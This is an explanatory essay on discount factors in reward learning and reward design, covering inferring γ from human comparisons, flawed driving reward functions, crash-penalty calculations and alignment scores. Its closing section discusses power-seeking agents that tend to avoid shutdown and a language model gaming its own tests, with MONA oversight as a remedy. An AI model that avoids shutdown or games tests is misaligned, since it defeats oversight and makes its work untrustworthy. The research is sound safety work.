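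Comparisons of short segments reveal hardly more about γ. Suppose one segment has a reward of 1 at its third step, the other has no reward, and the observer already knows the size of the reward. The person picks the rewarded segment 72.7% of the time if her γ is 0.99 and 73.1% if it is 0.999. Separating these figures by two standard errors takes about 64,000 comparisons. If the reward comes 200 steps after the start, the percentages are 53% and 69%, and about 40 comparisons are enough, but the person has to judge segments more than 200 steps long.

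Regret includes the value of what follows a segment, so the discount affects it even when the segment is one step long. Knox and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons, every pair (R, γ) that fits regret-based preferences has the correct optimal policies, even if the observer doesn't know γ beforehand. They also show that preferences based on partial return don't always guarantee this, for example when episodes vary in length. Adding a constant to every reward then changes which policies are optimal without changing any preference between segments of equal length.

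The guarantee for regret covers optimal policies in the original environment, but not γ itself. Under the earlier correction R + (γ − g)V(s′), every one-step segment has the same regret at discount g as it has under the original reward at γ. Longer segments can give more information about γ, but potential shaping leaves regret unchanged even if the observer knows γ. The misleading rewards for the storeroom and workshop therefore perfectly fit any number of the person's regret-based comparisons at γ = 0.9.

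In Marklund and Van Roy's model, shaping changes each segment's score by −Φ of its first state, so it affects the predicted preferences if the comparisons include segments with different starting states. However, the model defines the person's preferences by the limit as γ approaches 1 and adds up rewards without a discount. For someone with γ = 0.9, the value of the final state should count for 90% after a one-step segment and 81% after a two-step segment, and no single list of state values can represent both.

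Setting the wrong discount can distort the learned rewards even if every answer is accurate. Suppose someone only counts coins, so she doesn't care whether a coin appears in the first step of a segment or the tenth. If the algorithm assumes γ = 0.9, it gives the late coin a weight of 0.39, and only a coin reward of 0 would explain her indifference. But she also tends to prefer a coin to no coin, which implies a positive reward, so the learned reward falls between 0 and the true value. If the true reward is 1, and half the questions compare the early coin with the late one while the other half compare the early coin with no coin, the learned reward is about 0.7.

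Knox and colleagues suggest inferring the rewards and training the agent with the same discount that people apply when they judge segments. They call this guidance speculative because they know of no rigorous study of discounting in this kind of learning. They are also sceptical of assuming that human judges discount with a constant γ below 1, except for people trained to do so, such as in some financial settings.

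### Whether the extra freedom is worth it

Learning γ makes optimisation harder, but only modestly for a single constant, because an algorithm can solve for the rewards at each of 101 values of γ from 0 to 1. With three experts, each with their own γ, the same spacing gives about a million combinations, and Yao and colleagues instead used a search method that concentrates on promising ones. On one task, the search took at most 100 rounds. A separate discount for each of 12 state-action pairs would give about 10²⁴ combinations, and choosing among them would require far more data.

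The added ambiguity is a weaker argument for fixing γ than it seems. Fixing γ picks one of the many reward and discount pairs that fit the person's behavior, often for reasons unrelated to the person, without showing that the others are wrong. This is acceptable if the agent will stay in the environment where the data was collected, or if the designer has independent evidence about γ. Otherwise the choice affects how the agent behaves when delays change.

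Letting an algorithm choose γ is no improvement if γ has little effect on the data. The algorithm will still return a value, but that value may reflect noise or the algorithm's bias toward small rewards. Learning the reward and γ together does help when the data include different delays or several people who share the same goals.

A designer can sometimes create that variation easily. At the fork, the pairs with γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9 agree when the large parcel is five steps away. When it is 20 steps away, it is worth 1.64 under the first pair and 0.39 under the second, compared with 1 for the small parcel, so a few choices at that distance would show which pair is wrong.

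## Designing reward and discount together

Most designers still write reward functions by hand. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They trained an agent, watched what it did, changed the rewards and trained again.

### How practitioners choose now

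*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications that apply reinforcement learning to self-driving cars and examined ten of them in detail, mostly by writing to their authors. All eight teams that described their design process used trial and error. Only one of the ten papers fully reported its reward function, its discount factor, the length of its time steps and the conditions for ending an episode.

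Eight of the ten teams used γ = 0.99 (though one of these values is the author's guess), one used 0.9 and one used 1. The time steps varied much more, from 33 milliseconds to two seconds. A γ of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of 100 steps, which was 3.3 seconds in one project and 200 seconds in another. The team that used 0.9 had steps of a tenth of a second, so its effective horizon was one second. The driving tasks differed too, but 0.99 is unlikely to have suited so many of them.

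Knox recommends working out how many steps it takes for a reward to lose 90% of its value, which is log(0.1)/log(γ). With steps of a tenth of a second, this takes about 2 seconds at γ = 0.9, 23 seconds at 0.99 and nearly 4 minutes at 0.999.

Booth and colleagues tested what happens when the discount changes and the rewards don't, using a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. The agent should go without hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

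They trained agents with 5,196 reward functions at γ = 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5, and for each γ ranked the reward functions by how long the agents went without hunger during training. The rankings barely agreed. On a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, the correlation was 0.07 between 0.99 and 0.8, 0.04 between 0.99 and 0.5, and 0.12 between 0.8 and 0.5. With one reward function, agents averaged about 94,000 of a possible 400,000 steps without hunger at γ = 0.8, but about 13,000 at γ = 0.99.

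A designer who has tuned rewards at one discount therefore can't assume that they will work at another. But the experiment doesn't show that the change in objective caused the disagreement, much of which may come from how quickly the agents learned. When Booth and colleagues changed only the learning rate, which has no effect on which policies are optimal, the correlation was just as low, at 0.11.

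In a second experiment, thirty experts each had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings, including γ, for the same game. To test the objectives themselves, Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy for each expert's reward function and discount. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of these policies avoided hunger as well as possible. When they were in opposite corners, only 47% did.

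The usual mistake was to rate how good each state is without considering how the rewards add up. One expert gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Under these rewards, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 at most steps. Of the experts, 83% reasoned this way at some point, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. Someone who ignores the sum will also overlook the discount, because the discount only matters when rewards are added up.

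Most participants in *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) had never taken an AI course. Fifteen participants watched videos of a robot or car and tried to specify an objective that would produce the same behaviour. 47% of their reward functions succeeded, but only 18% of their lists of goals did, often because the lists included facts that were no longer true at the end. In a follow-up with five people and clearer videos, 67% of the reward functions and 73% of the goal lists succeeded.

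The participants chose only rewards, because the study treats γ as part of the task. However, a γ below 1 can by itself give a robot a reason to finish quickly.

### Comparing trajectories and gambles

Knox and colleagues propose a test that a designer can run before training. The designer picks a few trajectories that people can easily rank and checks whether ranking them by return gives the same order. Their driving example compares a car that stays parked, which almost everyone would prefer, with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination.

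Of the nine reward functions for which both returns could be calculated, seven gave a higher return for crashing than for staying parked. One, for example, gives 1 for each metre of progress and subtracts at most 0.00002 for collision damage. A car that crashes halfway along a one-kilometre route gets about 500, and a parked car gets 0.

For the other two reward functions, they added a successful trip as an outcome and compared gambles. If a successful trip is better than staying parked and a crash is worse, then at some risk of crashing, driving and staying parked are equally good. One of the two reward functions gives 1 for crossing an intersection, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each step. Even without the step penalty, which counts against waiting, driving has a higher expected reward than staying parked whenever the risk of a crash is below 1 in 11.

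Knox and colleagues converted these risks into kilometres per collision. None of the nine reward functions required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. Even the strictest allows a car to crash 2,000 times as often as they roughly estimate such drivers do. The reward functions come from papers published between 2017 and 2020, and one was for a racing game. However, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still finds that research on self-driving cars puts too little emphasis on reward design.

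One objection is that with a realistic crash penalty, an agent that drives badly will correctly learn to stay parked and never improve. Knox and colleagues answer that engineers can start with a better policy, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

They computed all returns without a discount, which they consider correct for tasks that end, although nearly all of the papers used a discount during training. A reward function can pass the test at γ = 1 and fail it at the training discount. Suppose a car gets 1 for each of four steps, then crashes on the fifth and gets −5, while a parked car gets 0. Without a discount, the return from driving is −1, so staying parked is better. At γ = 0.9, the return is 3.44 − 3.28 = 0.16, so driving and crashing is better. A designer should therefore run the test at the training discount as well.

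### One crash penalty for two trips

The gamble test can also show that every crash penalty is wrong at a given discount. The following calculation uses the same three trajectories as the paper by Knox and colleagues, but does not appear in it. Arriving after n steps earns 1, crashing halfway earns −c, and staying parked earns 0.

Suppose the acceptable probability of a crash, p, is one in a million, which is plausible for fatal crashes. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing a death at $11.6 million in 2020, so a trip worth $11.60 to the passenger would justify a risk of about one in a million.

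At that risk, driving should be exactly as good as staying parked:

(1 − p) · γⁿ = p · c · γ^(n/2), so c = ((1 − p)/p) · γ^(n/2)

| γ | Right penalty for a trip of 100 steps | Right penalty for a trip of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.9999 | 995,000 | 951,000 |
| 0.999 | 951,000 | 606,000 |
| 0.99 | 605,000 | 6,600 |

Without a discount, a penalty of about one million is right for both trips, but at γ = 0.99 no single penalty works for both. If the designer sets the penalty to 605,000, the car takes the long trip only if the risk is below 1 in 92 million. If she sets it to 6,600, the car takes the short trip even at a risk of about 1 in 11,000.

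If each step is a tenth of a second, these trips last only 10 and 100 seconds. For a ten-minute trip, the right penalty at γ = 0.99 would be 0.00000008. This discount makes arriving worth 63% less if the trip takes ten seconds longer, and probably no passenger has that preference.

The designer can fix this by raising γ, though it doesn't have to be exactly 1. If she accepts any threshold between one in 500,000 and one in 2 million on both trips, a single penalty works whenever γ is above 0.997. Adding the ten-minute trip raises this minimum to about 0.9995.

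Alternatively, she can keep γ = 0.99 and make the penalty depend on the length of the trip, which the state then has to include. The penalty is then exactly right only for a crash halfway through the trip. On the short trip, with a penalty of 605,000, the acceptable risk is one in 1.65 million for a crash at the start and one in 605,000 for a crash at the end. To remove this difference, the state also has to include the number of steps so far.

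### Scoring a reward and discount against a person's ranking

A designer often has many comparisons and wants to know how well an objective fits all of them. Muslimani and colleagues calculate the alignment score mentioned at the start, which they call the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, as follows:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

Here P is the number of pairs of trajectories or gambles that have the same order in the person's ranking and the ranking by return, and Q is the number that have opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the ranking by return, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking.

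In the driving example from the start, the objective ranked a gamble with a 10% chance of crashing above staying parked. Most people would reverse those two but agree with the objective on the other five comparisons, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

In the corridor example, suppose the robot's owner prefers the large parcel to the small one and both to nothing. The original rewards score 1 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.9, the small parcel ranks above the large one, and the score falls to (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33.

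The coefficient gives every comparison the same weight, which is a weakness. The reward function that scored 0.67 makes a 10% chance of crashing acceptable, but it would get the same score if its only mistake were reversing two almost equally good trips. A designer should look at which comparisons fail as well as the score.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who chose between pairs of reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. All participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. With only the reward functions and this ranking, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and to 95% when they saw a plot of the rankings too. Their average workload rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the coefficient and to 1.83 with both the coefficient and the plot.

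These are large improvements, but the study was small and the conditions were favourable. The researchers generated the "expert" ranking from the game's true score, so it contained no mistakes, and the time it takes to produce a ranking didn't count. Participants chose between reward functions, so the study doesn't show whether the coefficient helps people choose a discount.

### Building a reward function from outcomes

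Knox says in his lecture that there are no best practices for designing rewards yet, but he sketches a procedure. The designer lists the outcomes that distinguish success from failure and finds a reward for each that adds up to the right total over a trajectory. She then combines the rewards with weights and adjusts the weights until the ranking matches her own. He also recommends keeping any rewards that serve as hints for learning in a separate function, which can have its own discount.

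*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) turns this into a formal three-step method. The designer starts with a description of the task and keeps asking why each objective matters. If she wants to avoid traffic and construction because they take time, the underlying objective is to save time, and the outcome to measure is the trip's duration.

The next step removes redundant outcomes. The designer draws a graph of which outcomes cause which others and assigns each outcome a measurement cost. An outcome is covered if she measures it or if all of its direct causes are covered. For example, if hard braking were the only cause of both brake wear and discomfort, measuring hard braking would cover both. A standard network algorithm finds the cheapest set of measurements that covers every outcome she cares about.

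The last step finds the weights by asking someone to choose between hypothetical trips. If she prefers a 20-minute trip for $10 to a 30-minute trip for $6, ten minutes must be worth more than $4 to her. The next question can split the remaining range of weights roughly in half, so the method needs few questions. But it assumes every answer is correct, so one mistake can permanently exclude the right weights. Choices between trips with certain outcomes also don't reveal how she feels about risk, so the designer still needs the gamble test.

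The framework has no discount factor. The weights apply to totals for a whole trip, and time matters only through the trip's duration, so each extra minute lowers the return by the same amount. This fits tasks that end, and it agrees with Knox's advice to leave them undiscounted. But in a task that never ends, every policy has an infinite duration. If engineers later train the agent at γ = 0.99, the weights may no longer produce the ranking the person gave.

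Shi and Knox don't report any experiments. A measurable outcome may not translate directly into a Markov reward. For example, peak acceleration, one of the outcomes they suggest, isn't a sum over steps, so the state has to record the highest acceleration so far.

### Searching for a discount that fits

If a designer isn't sure which discount is right, she can test several against the same comparisons. The procedure below combines the ideas so far:

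1. Collect comparisons that include different delays, along with some gambles that have no delay.
2. For each γ on a grid, such as 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, look for a reward function that satisfies all the comparisons. The linear program described earlier can do this.
3. If no reward function exists at some γ, find out which comparisons conflict there.
4. Check the remaining pairs (R, γ) against comparisons from other environments.

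As an example, give the small parcel a reward of 1 and call the large parcel's reward x. The robot's owner answers four questions:

- She prefers the large parcel after 10 steps to the small one now, so xγ¹⁰ is above 1.
- She prefers the small parcel now to the large one after 40 steps, so xγ⁴⁰ is below 1.
- She prefers the small parcel now to a 50% chance of the large one now, so x is below 2.
- She prefers an 80% chance of the large parcel now to the small one now, so x is above 1.25.

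| γ | Values of x that fit all four answers |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | none |
| 0.95 | 1.67 to 2 |
| 0.98 | 1.25 to 2 |
| 0.99 | 1.25 to 1.49 |
| 0.995 | none |
| 1 | none |

At γ = 0.9, the first answer requires x to be above 2.87, which conflicts with the third. At γ = 0.995, the second answer requires x to be below 1.22, which conflicts with the fourth. The two answers about delay wouldn't have limited γ on their own, because for every γ between 0 and 1 some x satisfies both. They limit γ only because the answers about gambles limit x.

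The table also helps the designer choose the next question. Suppose she asks whether the owner would take the large parcel after 20 steps or the small one now. With a discount factor of 0.95, the owner would take the small parcel for every remaining x, and with 0.99, the large one. If the owner takes the large one, the designer can rule out 0.95 and, at 0.98, keep only values of x above about 1.50.

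If no γ is consistent with all the owner's comparisons, the owner may have made a mistake, the state may be missing something she cares about, or a constant discount may not fit her preferences. The designer can repeat the questions whose answers conflict, or let the program violate some comparisons with a penalty and see which γ needs the smallest violations. If a conflict persists, the designer can add information to the state or let the discount vary between transitions.

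If several values of γ remain, the designer can compute the best policy for each remaining pair of reward and γ in the environments where she plans to use the agent. If the policies are the same, she can use whichever γ makes training easiest. If they differ, she needs more comparisons, with delays like those in the new environment. This check is worthwhile because many experts' choices in Hungry Thirsty worked in the easier layouts but failed when food and water were in opposite corners.

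The chosen γ is the evaluation discount, so the designer may still train at a lower one.

### Short horizons as a safety measure

Some researchers would deliberately give an agent a shorter horizon than the people it serves, because an agent that plans far ahead may find harmful ways to get reward. Knox's lecture quotes a proposal to bar developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. The worries behind the proposal include agents tampering with their rewards, seeking power or removing people who stand in their way.

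Turner and colleagues give a mathematical reason for part of this worry. They prove that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal for an agent with γ close to 1 to keep more final outcomes within reach. Shutdown leaves only one outcome, so such an agent would usually avoid it.

A small example shows how this depends on the discount. An agent can enter an "off" state and stay there forever, or go to a hub and from there to any of three rooms, where it stays forever. Each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. After multiplying both returns by 1−γ, the agent compares

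r(off) with (1−γ) · r(hub) + γ · (the highest reward among the three rooms)

The highest of three such random numbers averages 3/4, so the probability that the agent avoids being switched off is (1−γ)/2 + 3γ/4 = 1/2 + γ/4. This is 50% at γ = 0 and 72.5% at γ = 0.9. With 99 rooms instead of three, it is still 50% at γ = 0 but 94% at γ = 0.9.

Lowering γ weakens the tendency here. But designers don't draw rewards at random, and trained agents don't always follow optimal policies, so neither the theorem nor the example predicts what a particular agent will do.

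A short horizon also rules out many ordinary preferences. At γ below 0.5, an agent that likes meals prefers one meal now to any number of later ones. It won't save, study or repair anything unless the benefit comes almost immediately.

A low discount factor can make an agent less safe, because the agent gives little weight to delayed harm as well as delayed reward. Suppose a self-driving car acts every tenth of a second with γ = 0.9. A penalty of 100 for a crash ten seconds away is discounted to about 0.003, so the car has almost no reason to avoid the crash until it is much closer.

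A low discount factor also does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour. Adding (γ − g)·V(s′) to the rewards, as described earlier, makes an agent with a low discount factor g follow the best policy for a higher discount factor γ. A designer who uses this correction to restore long-term planning also restores any harmful plans that were optimal under γ.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to restore only the long-term behaviour that people understand. Their method is myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. At each step, an overseer judges how good the agent's action looks for the future, and the agent learns to maximise that approval plus its immediate reward. Training gives an action no credit for rewards that arrive at later steps.

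Suppose a language model writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and gets a reward of 1 if the program passes. The program passes strict tests 60% of the time and trivial tests every time. Ordinary training without a discount favours trivial tests, since their expected reward is 1 instead of 0.6. Purely myopic training favours neither, because the reward comes one step after the model writes the tests. If the overseer gives strict tests an approval reward of 0.8 and trivial ones 0.1, the model learns to write strict tests.

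Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on several tasks, including one of this kind, and found that it prevented multi-step tricks that agents learned under ordinary reinforcement learning.

With g = 0, the earlier correction adds γV(s′), the discounted value of what comes next. Here the overseer's approval takes the place of that term. If her approval always equalled γV(s′), the myopic agent would follow the same policy as a far-sighted one. The method is useful because she can withhold approval from a plan she doesn't understand or doesn't like, whereas V includes the value of every trick that leads to later reward.

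This also limits what the agent can achieve. If a move looks pointless to the overseer, the agent has no reason to make it, even if it would lead to high reward fifty steps later. The overseer could learn to recognise good moves by watching their results, but if she approves whatever led to high reward in the past, the agent again has an incentive to use tricks.
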